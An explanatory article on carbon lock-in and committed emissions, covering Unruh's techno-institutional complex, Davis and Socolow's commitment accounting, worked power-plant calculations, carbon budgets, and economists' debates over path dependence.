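# Carbon lock-in and committed emissions: how fast built infrastructure fixes the future, and what this implies for AI

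## What do carbon lock-in and committed emissions mean?

Carbon lock-in is the persistence of fossil-fuel systems because technologies, institutions and habits reinforce one another, even where alternatives are available. The business scholar Gregory Unruh named it in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). Committed emissions are the future CO2 that existing devices will release if they run for an assumed lifetime at an assumed rate. They measure only the part of lock-in that comes from physical equipment. Steven Davis and colleagues first estimated them for the whole world in 2010, and Davis and the physicist Robert Socolow developed a way to account for them each year in *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (2014).

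### One coal plant

A large coal-fired power plant has a capacity of about one gigawatt, or a billion watts. Few plants run at full power all year, and a plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power. Davis and Socolow give an average capacity factor of 44% for coal plants built worldwide between 2000 and 2012. They also give average emissions of 1,090 kilograms of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity. At those rates, a one-gigawatt plant releases about 4.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Over the 40-year lifetime that Davis and Socolow assume, it releases about 170 million tonnes, or 0.17 gigatonnes (a gigatonne, Gt, is a billion tonnes).

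The owner usually borrows money to build the plant and repays the loan over decades from electricity sales. Once the plant opens, the construction money is a sunk cost that no later decision can recover. The owner cannot turn a boiler and a turbine hall into something else, and can sell them only to someone who also wants to burn coal. Unruh borrows the term "sticky investments" for durable, specialised assets like these that are hard to trade.

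Sunk construction costs make an existing coal plant harder to displace than a proposed one. In an invented example, a new coal plant must earn $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $40 repays construction and $30 covers fuel, staff and upkeep. A cleaner source of equally dependable power costs $45, construction included. Anyone deciding what to build will choose the cleaner source. But the owner of an existing coal plant owes lenders the $40 whether or not the plant runs, so the owner compares $30 for carrying on with $45 for a replacement and keeps it open. The cleaner source would have to cost less than $30 to close the existing plant, although any cost below $70 is enough to prevent a new one.

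Real owners face a more complicated choice. Fuel prices change, upkeep costs rise with age, and a major repair is not a sunk cost until the owner has paid for it, so each large overhaul raises the question of closure again. Davis and Socolow note that physical failure seldom prompts a retirement, and that owners decide based on operating costs, replacement costs and revenues. Retirement dates can therefore change when prices or laws change.

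The plant also affects what other people build. Once a town has a rail line for coal, a high-voltage connection and a trained workforce, a second coal plant on the same site costs less than the first. Economists use the term path dependence when present choices depend on the order of past events. One source is increasing returns, which means that a technology tends to become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. A technology with an early lead can therefore keep it even when a rival would have served as well or better.

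### Why the total matters more than any one year

Much of the CO2 that people release stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to those of earlier years. Climate scientists have found that the resulting warming is close to proportional to the running total. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) uses a central value of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 Gt of CO2. The coal plant's 167 million tonnes would therefore cause about the same eventual warming whether it released them over 40 years or ran twice as hard and released them over 20.

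Annual figures can therefore mislead. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, a summary of the Global Carbon Project's yearly accounts, projects 38.2 Gt of fossil CO2 for the year, a fall of 0.4%, largely because oil use dropped after the conflict in Iran. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the range around that projection as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. A fall of 0.4% is about 0.15 Gt, slightly less than the lifetime emissions of one average gigawatt of coal capacity. A decision to build one such plant can thus commit the world to more CO2 than the projected fall for the year, but the annual accounts will record those emissions only gradually over the following decades.

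The near-proportional link also lets us calculate how much CO2 would produce a given amount of warming. A carbon budget is the total CO2 that can still be released while keeping a stated chance of staying below a temperature limit. For the 1.5 °C budget, Forster and colleagues start with human-induced warming, which averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and expect gases and particles other than CO2 to add another 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C for CO2, or around 360 Gt from the middle of the decade, at 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt. People had emitted 213 Gt of this by the end of 2025, and a further 7 Gt is subtracted for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded figures leave about 140 Gt, while the published estimate is 130 Gt from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below the limit. At the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year, that would last a little more than three years.

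A carbon budget is an estimate, and scientists revise it. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 Gt. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports that the 130 Gt estimate did not change from one year to the next, even though the world emitted about 42 Gt in between, because a reassessment found that human-induced warming had risen less than expected. The budget also depends on the odds chosen, and the same source gives 30 Gt for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues say their estimates could shift by around 200 Gt in either direction, more than the central budget for 1.5 °C, depending on whether methane and other non-CO2 emissions are successfully cut. Any claim that existing plants will "use up" the budget should therefore state the temperature, the odds and the starting date.

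### Devices, the climate and institutions

Climate writers use the word "committed" in several senses that are easy to confuse. The coal plant's committed emissions are the CO2 that it has not yet released but will release if it keeps operating. If the owner shuts the plant after 25 years, its remaining committed emissions fall to zero that day.

Committed warming is a property of the climate system. The oceans heat up slowly, so the surface temperature lags behind the greenhouse gases in the air, and for years many people concluded that much further warming was already "in the pipeline" whatever people did. Matthews and Weaver (2010), in *Committed climate warming*, argued that this misreads the science. Warming would continue if the concentration of greenhouse gases stayed constant, but keeping it constant requires enough continued emissions to replace the CO2 that oceans and plants absorb.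 If CO2 emissions stopped altogether, the concentration would fall, and temperatures would quickly stabilise or even decline. On this view, the main cause of future warming is that economies and societies are slow to change.

Climate scientists call the temperature change that would follow an end to net CO2 emissions the zero emissions commitment. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) examined it across many climate models in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* Its size is still uncertain, and this matters because the remaining carbon budget is so small. When Forster and colleagues include this uncertainty, along with the uncertainty about other gases and feedbacks, some budgets for a high chance of staying within low temperature limits are negative. A negative budget would mean that the world is committed to passing the limit even if emissions stopped at once, and could return below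 it only by removing CO2 from the air.

The source of the delay matters for cutting emissions, because governments and owners do close power plants, but no government can shorten the ocean's response time. A 2010 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate argued that the source hardly matters in practice, since the globe will keep warming in every realistic scenario. That is fair for someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

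Institutions cause another kind of persistence. Laws, regulators, lenders, trade unions and engineering schools grew up around fossil fuels, and they outlast any one plant. A regulator that has approved coal plants for 30 years has staff, rules and working relationships suited to approving the next one. Unruh uses the term "techno-institutional complex" for a large technological system together with the public and private institutions that build, use, finance and regulate it. He cites research by the economist Oliver Williamson, who found that formal institutions such as legal structures change over decades, and informal ones such as customs over centuries. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis et al., 2016), a review that Unruh co-wrote, adds users' habits as a third type of lock-in, alongside infrastructure and institutions.

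Committed emissions and institutional lock-in can each end without the other. If an owner closes a coal plant and the authorities license a new one on the same site, the old plant's committed emissions disappear but the institutional lock-in remains. A country may also break with its old policy by banning new coal plants while its existing plants keep emitting for decades.

### Persistent, not permanent

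Both founding papers contain a warning against reading too much into their terms. Unruh describes lock-in as a persistent state that creates barriers to alternatives, not as a permanent condition. He points to lighting, which went from whale oil to gas to electricity, and to freight, which moved from canals to railways to trucks. In his reading, the improvements that incumbent firms make when a rival appears have tended to delay the replacement of established systems but not prevent it.

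Past transitions offer limited reassurance because they show that replacement comes, but not when. Unruh himself says that fossil-fuel systems are possibly the largest of their kind in history and have no real precedent. A delay of ten or twenty years is a nuisance for most technologies, but for fossil fuels it does lasting damage, since ten more years of emissions at the 2026 rate would add about 380 Gt of CO2 to the running total, or roughly 0.17 °C of warming.

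Davis and Socolow caution that "'Committed' does not mean inevitable." They give the example of a device that releases one unit of CO2 a year and is expected to last five years. When it starts up, the accountant records a commitment of five units. If the owner scraps it after four years, the accountant corrects the entry to four, and if it runs for a sixth year, to six. A committed-emissions figure therefore estimates how much CO2 will follow if the machines run as long and as hard as assumed, and it needs regular correction as plants close early or stay open late.

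### What "irreversible" can mean

Some of the damage is irreversible on any timescale that matters to people now alive. Matthews and Solomon (2013), in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*, cite studies which found that the warming from past CO2 emissions will last at least 1,000 years. In principle, people could undo it by removing CO2 from the air. But according to the Global Carbon Project, the newer removal methods, which exclude tree planting, currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year. Matthews and Solomon add that the persistence of past warming does not make further warming unavoidable.

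Society can still prevent the CO2 that existing plants have yet to release, at a price. In the invented example above, early retirement (closing a working plant before the end of its assumed lifetime) means paying $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity that the old plant would supply for $30. The plant generates about 3.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so closing it adds about $58 million a year for as long as it would otherwise have run. A charge of about $14 per tonne of CO2 would make the two options cost the owner the same.

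The unpaid construction loan does not belong in that sum, because closing the plant early does not use up any more steel or labour. But the debt does affect who opposes the closure. A plant that closes with half its debt outstanding becomes a stranded asset, one that loses its value before its owner has recovered the cost. Shareholders, lenders, electricity customers or taxpayers must then bear the loss, so each of these groups has reason to prefer that the plant stay open.

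The cost of reversing lock-in therefore grows with the amount of infrastructure built. Replacing ten such plants early costs ten times as much as replacing one, and probably more if everyone wants replacements in the same few years and the necessary factories and power lines do not yet exist. The cost also depends on age, since closing a plant with 35 years left gives up far more cheap electricity and leaves far more debt unpaid than closing one with five. It can also fall over time, because cleaner technologies have increasing returns too. If the replacement in the example fell from $45 to below $30, the owner would close the plant without outside pressure. But each year of waiting adds another 4.2 million tonnes of CO2 that can no longer be prevented.

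### Why the carbon case is useful

Unruh lists the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS video cassette and the light-water nuclear reactor among the standard examples of path dependence in technology. These cases are mostly histories of how an early lead became a lasting one. They do not measure how much future use to expect from the existing stock of keyboards or reactors.

Researchers have estimated how much past construction of fossil-fuel infrastructure determines future emissions. Davis and Socolow used a commercial database of 95,529 fossil-fuel generators and found or estimated a starting year for 96% of them. They chose an assumed lifetime after examining 5,841 closed generators with recorded opening and closing dates. The work was easier because power plants are large and few enough to list one by one, and because the harm from all of them can be added up in a single unit, the tonne of CO2.

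No such count exists for the institutional side of lock-in. Unruh did not attempt a formal model because he thought methods for modelling technologies and institutions together were at a very early stage. Sixteen years later, Seto and colleagues still described efforts to quantify carbon lock-in as limited and scattered. Researchers studying dependence on another technology, including AI, can borrow a method for counting machines from the carbon case, but only a description of the laws and habits that keep people using them.

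## How do technologies and institutions hold fossil fuels in place?

Engineers keep finding equipment that would cut fuel use and save money, yet buyers adopt much of it slowly. Unruh built his theory of lock-in around this puzzle. He cites a 1980 British Department of Energy study that found cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy intensity (the energy it uses per unit of economic output) by 20%. In 1990, after those savings had been made, a second study found another 20%. Many economists doubt such findings. They argue that people would already own the equipment if it saved money, so the engineers must have overlooked a cost. Other researchers attribute the slow adoption to buyers, who may lack information or may not pay the energy bill themselves.

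Unruh looked for another cause of carbon lock-in in the systems each machine belongs to. A driver who wants to give up petrol needs somewhere else to refuel and a mechanic who can repair a different engine, and no one will provide either for just one customer.

### How an early lead grows

When several designs compete to meet the same demand, four effects help whichever one sells most. Its makers spread their fixed costs over more units, and they learn from experience how to build it better. Buyers grow confident that a popular design will last. Networks also become more useful as they grow, as a telephone does when more people own one.

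The economist W. Brian Arthur showed with simple arithmetic how these effects can turn a small lead into a permanent one. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces his figures. Some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer technology B. Each buyer's payoff starts at 10 for the preferred technology and 8 for the other, and a technology's payoff rises by one point for every ten sales. While sales are close, people buy what they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 sales, even people who prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so everyone buys A from then on. B could have won if a few more of the people who prefer it had happened to buy early.

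In another version of the model, buyers all choose the technology that is worse in the long run. A's value to a buyer starts at 10 points and rises by one point for every ten sales, while B's starts at 4 and rises by three. If everyone chose B, buyers after about the 30th would be better off than if everyone chose A. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. Each later buyer finds A at least as far ahead and does the same, so B never gets the sales it needs to improve. After 90 sales A is worth 19 points, while B would have been worth 31.

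Arthur's model covers only buyers and products. Unruh added an account of how firms, lenders, professions and governments arrange themselves around a design after it has won.

### The petrol car in the United States

Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol vehicles were all possible replacements for the horse and carriage. Fifteen years earlier, petrol had looked the least promising of the three because it was noisy, dirty, complicated and dangerous. Unruh gives several reasons for its success. Petrol was very cheap because refiners produced it as a hazardous by-product of kerosene. Chance also helped. Steam cars refilled with water at public horse troughs until the authorities closed the troughs. A petrol vehicle's win in an 1895 race led the carmaker Olds to switch to petrol engines. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better, which attracted more buyers.

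Makers of steam and electric cars went out of business, and so did most makers of petrol cars. By the 1920s a few dozen American manufacturers remained, and by 1955 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler held 90% of the domestic market. The survivors shifted from inventing new kinds of car to improving the petrol car, and organised their work around it. General Motors divided engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for a subsystem such as ignition, fuel or lubrication. An electric motor has no ignition or fuel system, so a switch to electric cars would have made much of this expertise useless.

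Other industries grew up around the car. Manufacturers needed glass and rubber, road builders needed asphalt and concrete, and drivers needed filling stations and motels. Standards such as octane ratings let refiners and engine makers plan for each other's products but raised the cost of incompatible ones. A company with a new kind of vehicle had to persuade fuel suppliers and repair shops to invest at the same time, and each had reason to wait for the others.

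Finance also favoured the incumbents. Nearly 90% of the capital that American companies invested between 1952 and 1995 came from their own cash flow and retained profits, so the firms with the most to invest were those already selling the winning design. Banks preferred borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying debt. Inventors with different designs usually had to rely on venture capital or government research money, which cost more or came with stricter conditions.

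People also built careers and associations around the car. The YMCA and car owners' clubs opened schools for mechanics, and universities set up departments of highway and automobile engineering. The Society of Automotive Engineers was founded in 1905, and the United Auto Workers union in the 1930s. Magazines such as *Motor Age* published enthusiastic articles about the car's future. Most of these groups existed to teach, bargain or exchange advice, but their members all did better when people drove more, which gave them a shared political interest.

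The lobby for public roads included the American Automobile Association, the Portland Cement Association, the Rubber Association of America, the National Paving Brick Association and scores of others. It won large road-building programmes. New roads let drivers reach more places, so people drove more and paid more in fuel taxes and registration fees, which governments spent on more roads. During the Second World War the US government also put more than $30 billion into the car industry for national security. It supported the system rather than any one company, and sued General Motors under competition law while it was extending the road network and protecting oil supplies.

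Unruh calls this combination of cars, roads, suppliers, associations and agencies a techno-institutional complex. His history clearly traces how the complex grew, but it cannot show that each link was necessary. Petrol cars had the advantage of cheap fuel and might have won without the race or the horse troughs. Unruh also relies on a single country. A stronger test would add a comparison with places where the same car arrived but the road lobby did not.

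### A guaranteed return on power plants

Electricity also had competing designs. Thomas Edison opened a direct-current system in New York in 1882, but it could send power less than two kilometres. Alternating current, which Westinghouse backed, could travel much further, so companies could build large plants near supplies of coal and serve whole regions from them. Alternating current won in the 1890s. Since a second set of power lines along the same street would be wasteful, most governments treated electricity as a natural monopoly and either owned the company or regulated its prices.

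American regulators let private electricity companies earn a return on the money they invested. Unruh puts it at 5–10% a year before inflation, which is modest, but government policy removed nearly all the risk. In an invented example, a regulator allows 8%. A company with $1 billion of plant earns $80 million a year, and if it builds another plant for $500 million, it earns $40 million more. If it instead helps customers insulate their homes so that nobody needs the new plant, it earns nothing extra, so it applies to build. Larger plants make electricity cheaper and more reliable, customers buy more appliances, demand rises, and the regulator approves the next plant.

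A guaranteed return rewards expansion of any kind, including wind farms, so it does not by itself explain the preference for fossil fuels. Unruh argues that regulators avoid unfamiliar technology because a blackout could cost them their jobs, and that some later go to work for the companies they supervised. Because coal was the familiar option, the guaranteed return ended up rewarding the expansion of coal.

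### Three types of lock-in

Unruh describes carbon lock-in as a single chain from machines to laws. Seto and colleagues divide lock-in into three types because each has a different cause and changes at a different speed.

| Type | What keeps it going | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructural and technological | Sunk costs, long construction times, and equipment that works only with other equipment | Decades for power plants, longer for many buildings and street layouts |
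| Institutional | Groups that gain from existing rules defend them and use their gains to shape new ones | Decades for laws and government agencies |
| Behavioural | Repeated choices become habits, and shared norms set what people regard as normal | Sometimes centuries for norms, though some have changed within a generation or so |

Infrastructural lock-in extends beyond the equipment that burns fuel. Pipelines, refineries and filling stations emit little themselves, but they have almost no use without fossil fuels, so their owners also want fuel sales to continue. Seto and colleagues found no general estimate of how much this infrastructure adds to lock-in. Estimates of the emissions that the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline would add ranged from zero to 110 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, because they depended on assumptions about what oil companies would do without it.

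Institutional lock-in is usually deliberate. An industry that lobbies for a permanent tax break wants it to be hard to remove, whereas the owner of a coal plant does not build it to make climate policy harder. Seto and colleagues therefore expect institutional lock-in to be more common and stronger than technological lock-in. They also point out that it can support renewable energy. Germany passed a law in favour of renewable electricity, which attracted investors and created an industry with its own lobby. Traditional power companies tried to overturn it, and when they failed, investors gained confidence and renewables grew faster.

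The evidence on behaviour is thinner. In a study of 14,000 Brussels residents, recent movers were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than people who had lived in the same home for over three years, which suggests that habits weaken when daily life changes. Drivers given a free one-month bus pass were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired. But a review of 77 studies of efforts to change how people travel judged fewer than a fifth to be methodologically strong, and only half of those found a reduction in car use. Seto and colleagues say there is very little evidence on how long different kinds of behavioural lock-in last. The table's estimate of "centuries" comes from general research on social norms, though family size and attitudes to smoking have changed much faster.

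The three types of lock-in reinforce one another. Suburbs built for cars make buses inconvenient, so residents vote for roads, and the roads encourage more suburbs. If a government changes only one part of this cycle, the other parts are likely to counteract the change.

### Scoring lock-in

Descriptions like these do not tell a government which technology to worry about first. Erickson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, tried to rank technologies with four measures:

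- **Equipment lifetime:** the number of years the equipment normally runs.
- **Over-committed emissions:** the lifetime CO2 from equipment that the world would install between 2015 and 2030 on a high-carbon path, minus the amount on a path meant to keep warming to 2 °C. If a country builds two identical coal plants where the low-carbon path has one, it over-commits the lifetime emissions of one plant.
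- **Financial barrier:** the carbon price at which running the existing equipment would cost as much as building and running a cleaner replacement.
- **Institutional reinforcement:** the technology's market share in 2030 on the high-carbon path, divided by its share on the low-carbon path. Coal power had 44% of the market on one path and 23% on the other, for a score of 1.9.

Coal power ranked highest overall. Its plants lasted 45 years on average and accounted for 200 of the 270 Gt of over-committed CO2. Gas power came next, with 25 Gt, followed by petrol and diesel passenger cars, with 14 Gt. The order changes if we look only at cost. A carbon price of about $20 per tonne would be enough to replace gas plants and about $30 to replace coal plants, but it would take more than $1,000 to retire cars early. A new car is expensive and saves only a few tonnes of CO2 a year, so it makes far more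 sense to influence the purchase than to scrap a working vehicle. (Seto and colleagues, describing the same study, say that coal can need a price of up to $100.)

These rankings are based on scenarios the International Energy Agency published in 2014, not on a count of what people built. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that other scenarios could give different results, especially for gas, whose price varies widely. They also had to assume how fast wind power and other replacements would become cheaper.

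The measure of institutions is the weakest of the four. Erickson and colleagues considered using research spending, campaign donations or jobs, but chose market share because it was available worldwide and because larger industries tend to have more support. A ratio of two projected market shares does not directly measure lobbying or regulation. Two industries expected to shrink by the same proportion would get the same score, even if one had strong political support and the other had none. The study can therefore compare the cost of replacing machines, but it does not show how much of the resistance comes from institutions.

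### Did inferior technologies really win?

Economists have disputed the theory behind lock-in since the 1990s. The main critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that past choices affect present ones, but argue that this is often harmless. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but nobody loses by it. In the second, people regret the choice later but could not have known better at the time. In the third, people knew of a better and feasible option but failed to take it. They consider only the third a market failure, and expect it to be rare.

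They offer a practical reason to expect it to be rare, which is that someone can profit by correcting a wrong choice if the loss from it is large enough. In Arthur's second example, technology B would eventually have yielded 31, compared with 19 for A. A company that owned B and foresaw this could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later.

Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the best-known historical case, the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David had argued that QWERTY survived although the rival Dvorak layout was much faster to type on. According to Puffert, they showed that the claims of a dramatic advantage for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put it at 2–6% at most. They suggested that makers of rival typewriters could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so when QWERTY was becoming dominant.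 The keyboard is thus poor evidence that markets choose badly, although its early history may still have been path dependent.

Railway gauge is a better example of persistence. George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred a wider gauge. Puffert calls the survival of old equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. None of Stephenson's gauge-specific equipment is still in use, but his gauge survived because new trains and track had to work with those already in place. Committed emissions cover only the trivial form, because they count what existing equipment will emit before it wears out. They leave out replacement plants built to suit the same mines, railways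 and power lines, which would prolong fossil fuel use in the way that new trains and track prolonged the use of Stephenson's gauge.

How far this criticism applies to carbon depends on how much damage CO2 does. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a firm that keeps inferior equipment because running it costs less than buying something better. They call this first-degree path dependence, which involves no inefficiency. The coal plant described earlier, which costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and $45 to replace, fits their description exactly as long as CO2 does no damage. If each tonne does more than $14 of damage, society loses by keeping the plant open even though the owner gains.

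Carbon lock-in can therefore arise even from sensible decisions. Power companies may have chosen coal because it was the best fuel available when hardly anyone counted CO2 as a cost. Lock-in requires only that owners do not pay for the damage they cause and that the cost of switching discourages them from stopping. A carbon tax could correct the first problem, which is an ordinary market failure, but the firms, unions and regulators that grew up with fossil fuels have reasons to oppose one. Unruh's account of institutions helps explain this opposition, which a theory of unpriced pollution alone does not.

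Liebowitz and Margolis have another defence, which is harder to assess. They weigh the effort of arranging a reform against its benefits, and if the effort is greater, they conclude that no feasible improvement exists. Taken far enough, this reasoning makes any arrangement that survives efficient by definition. David argued that the category of third-degree path dependence was incoherent.

### What would count against the theory?

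Unruh's account is open to a similar complaint. He says that carbon systems resist replacement, but also that new technologies have always replaced old systems eventually. The theory therefore fits both a coal industry that survives and one that collapses after a delay, and neither outcome can refute it unless someone says in advance how long the delay should last.

If lock-in is real, past conditions should affect what people do now, even after those conditions have changed. Hawkins-Pierot and Wagner (2022) tested this by comparing factories that opened when electricity was cheap with factories that opened when it was expensive. Those that opened when it was cheap continued to produce less per unit of energy. This difference could fully explain why electricity prices in a factory's opening year still affected its later energy use. The study supports the part of the theory that concerns equipment,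 but it did not test whether lobbies and regulators matter.

A test of the institutional part would compare places with similar fuel prices and power plants of similar age, but with fossil-fuel industries of different political strength. If plants closed at the same rate in all of them, the institutions in Unruh's chain would have little effect on closures. The record of plant closures comes closest to such a comparison.

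Evidence that the sceptical economists are right about hidden costs would also count against the theory. If cleaner equipment cost more than it saved once everything was counted, including climate damage, people would have good reason to keep what they have, and lock-in would not be needed to explain why they do.

Unruh did not use a formal model, but later researchers have supplied part of one. *Learning or Lock-in* (Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann, 2010) simulates competition between energy technologies and finds that even small market imperfections could let one dominate for a time. This shows that the economic half of the argument is consistent, but not that real markets behave this way. That depends on how closely one technology can substitute for another and how fast each improves.

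### Outside shocks and new mismatches

Unruh (2002) argued in a follow-up article that escaping carbon lock-in may require forces from outside the system, because the system's parts all support one another. The oil embargoes of the 1970s were one such outside shock. France responded by investing heavily in nuclear power, whose share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Britain's nuclear share rose only from 12% to 19% over the same period. Seto and colleagues use this contrast to argue that a shock creates an opportunity, and that how a country uses it depends on its existing politics and institutions. The comparison gives their argument some support, but Britain also had its own coal and North Sea oil and gas, so institutions were not the only difference.

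Shocks are also easier to identify afterwards than to predict, and some change has come gradually. Thirty years ago, wind and solar power supplied almost no electricity in Denmark, Ireland, Germany, Britain and Spain. They now meet between 30% and 70% of demand there. Wansleben (2026), in *Mismatch Crises*, argues that lock-in no longer describes these countries well, because it assumes a stable fossil-fuel system that no longer exists. But he also argues, borrowing an idea from the economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez, that a new technology can spread faster than the networks and rules it needs, and that conflict then grows as the technology succeeds.

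Wansleben's clearest example is the power grid. Engineers built it to carry electricity from a few large plants near cities and factories, but wind farms are often far from these customers. When the lines are full, grid operators pay some generators to stop and pay others, often gas plants closer to the customers, to start. Grid companies in Germany estimate that new transmission lines will cost €360–390 billion by 2045. Opponents of renewables can then blame wind and solar power for costs that he attributes to an outdated grid.

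The decline of an old system can cause its own problems. For example, a gas network that loses half its customers still costs nearly as much to maintain. As richer households install heat pumps and leave, the company must spread the cost over the remaining customers, many of whom cannot afford to switch. If it closes the network early instead, some of them will be left with new boilers they cannot use.

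Wansleben's paper is conceptual, and most of its examples come from Germany and Britain. He does not measure whether these conflicts slow the transition, and he says they are not automatically a reason to slow it down. But the conflicts complicate Arthur's model, in which each sale of a technology makes the next one easier. That may hold for solar panels and batteries, whose prices fall as factories make more of them, but not necessarily for the grid they connect to, where each new wind farm can make the next one harder to use until someone builds more lines.

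## How are committed emissions calculated?

To calculate committed emissions, Davis and Socolow use four facts about each machine that burns fossil fuels: the year it started operating, the number of years they expect it to run, its annual emissions and, if it has closed, the year it closed. For a power plant, the calculation is:

*Remaining committed emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × CO2 per megawatt-hour × remaining years*

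A power plant's annual electricity generation is its capacity times its capacity factor times 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Multiplying that by the CO2 the plant releases per megawatt-hour gives its annual emissions. Multiplying those by its remaining years, which are its expected lifetime minus its age, gives its committed emissions. Researchers add up the results for every plant to get a figure for a country or the world.

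### One gigawatt of coal and one of gas

The table compares the one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) coal plant from earlier with a gas plant of the same size, again using Davis and Socolow's averages for plants built between 2000 and 2012.

| | Coal | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 44% | 35% |
| Electricity per year | 3.85 million MWh | 3.07 million MWh |
| CO2 per MWh | 1,090 kg | 659 kg |
| CO2 per year | 4.2 million tonnes | 2.0 million tonnes |
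| CO2 over 40 years | 168 million tonnes | 81 million tonnes |
| Davis and Socolow's published figure | 167 million tonnes | 83 million tonnes |

Rounding explains the small difference for coal, but the difference for gas is slightly too large to be explained that way. Davis and Socolow may have averaged the results for individual plants, whereas the table multiplies averages together. If the gas plants that ran most also released more CO2 per megawatt-hour, averaging plant by plant would give the higher figure.

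As a rule of thumb from these results, about 6 GW of new coal capacity or 12 GW of new gas capacity commits the world to 1 Gt of CO2. Gas commits half as much per gigawatt partly because the gas plants ran less. For the same amount of electricity, they released about 60% as much CO2 as the coal plants. If they had run at the coal plants' 44% capacity factor, each gigawatt would have committed about 102 million tonnes, so 10 GW would have been enough to commit 1 Gt.

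A particular plant can be far from average. Global Energy Monitor, a research organisation that tracks power plants around the world, calculates a plant's CO2 per megawatt-hour by multiplying the heat a plant of that design needs for each unit of electricity by the CO2 its type of coal releases per unit of heat. Global Energy Monitor's *Estimating carbon dioxide emissions from coal plants* uses the example of an efficient one-gigawatt plant with a capacity factor of 80%. Such a plant releases about 900 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour, less than the average in the table. But it runs so much more than the average plant that it emits 6.3 million tonnes a year instead of 4.2 million.

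### Keeping the account from year to year

Plants open, run and close every year, so Davis and Socolow treat the remaining commitment like the balance of an account:

*Next year's remaining commitment = this year's remaining commitment + lifetime emissions of new devices − CO2 released during the year ± revisions of lifetime*

Accountants revise a plant's committed emissions upward if it closes later than assumed and downward if it closes earlier. They could also revise the figure downward if the owner fitted equipment to capture the plant's CO2.

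Suppose a country has ten average one-gigawatt coal plants, each with 20 years left. Each emits 4.2 million tonnes a year, so the remaining commitment is 840 million tonnes. Over the next year they emit 42 million tonnes, which reduces the commitment to 798 million. On the last day of the year, one plant closes 19 years early, which removes another 80 million, and a new plant with a 40-year lifetime opens, which adds 168 million. The remaining commitment is now 886 million tonnes. It has grown by 46 million tonnes, even though the country still has ten plants and the same annual emissions, because the new plant has more years ahead of it than the one it replaced.

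Annual emissions reports do not show this change. In Princeton University's *Coal's continued dominance of global industrialization must be made more vivid*, a press release about the 2014 paper, Socolow compares governments that rely on such reports to pilots whose instrument panel lacks a crucial dial. In 2012 the world's fossil-fuel power plants released 14 Gt of CO2, while the plants that opened that year committed the world to about 19 Gt over an assumed 40-year lifetime, so the balance rose by about 5 Gt before any revisions. Power plant commitments since 1950 totaled 629 Gt, of which the plants had released 322 Gt by 2012, leaving 307 Gt.

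Davis and Socolow record a plant's committed emissions when it starts operating, and many proposed plants never get that far. Carbon Brief's *Mapped* reports that between 2010 and 2019 developers built or started building only 35% of the coal capacity they had planned. Counting plants only once they operate leaves out the other 65%, but it also assigns no committed emissions to a half-built plant, even though much of its construction cost is already sunk.

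### The effect of the assumed lifetime

Davis and Socolow call the expected lifetime the most important assumption in the method. They used a reference lifetime of 40 years for every generator, whatever its fuel, size or country, then repeated the calculation with four other lifetimes. The table gives the power sector's remaining commitments in 2012.

| Assumed lifetime | World | China | United States |
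|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98 Gt | 48 Gt | 8 Gt |
| 30 years | 192 Gt | 88 Gt | 18 Gt |
| 40 years | 307 Gt | 129 Gt | 34 Gt |
| 50 years | 439 Gt | 171 Gt | 57 Gt |
| 60 years | 578 Gt | 212 Gt | 84 Gt |

Halving the assumed plant lifetime from 40 to 20 years cuts the world total of committed emissions by about two-thirds, because plants younger than 20 each lose 20 years of future emissions and older plants drop out of the total. The assumed lifetime matters more for older fleets. Raising it from 40 to 50 years doubles the remaining commitment of a 30-year-old plant, from 10 years to 20, but increases a new plant's by only a quarter. Raising it from 30 to 50 years more than triples the total for the United States, which had many older plants in 2012, and roughly doubles the total for China, which had built most of its plants recently.

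Davis and Socolow's corrections for plants that closed early or stayed open longer than expected provide a rough check on the assumed lifetime of 40 years. With that lifetime, they added 13 Gt for late closures and subtracted 7 Gt for early ones. With 20 years, they would have had to add 98 Gt for late closures. With 50 years, they would have added 3 Gt and subtracted 15 Gt. The corrections come closest to cancelling out at 40 years. But this check depends on plants old enough to have closed or outlived their expected dates, and anything built after 1990 was still under 23 years old.

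Plants older than the assumed lifetime need a separate rule, because the formula would give them a negative number of remaining years. Davis and Socolow treated all generators over 40 years old as if they would close immediately. Giving them another five years would have added 7 Gt. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, also assumed a 40-year lifetime for power plants, but spread the closure of older ones over the next five years to avoid a sudden and unrealistic drop in emissions.

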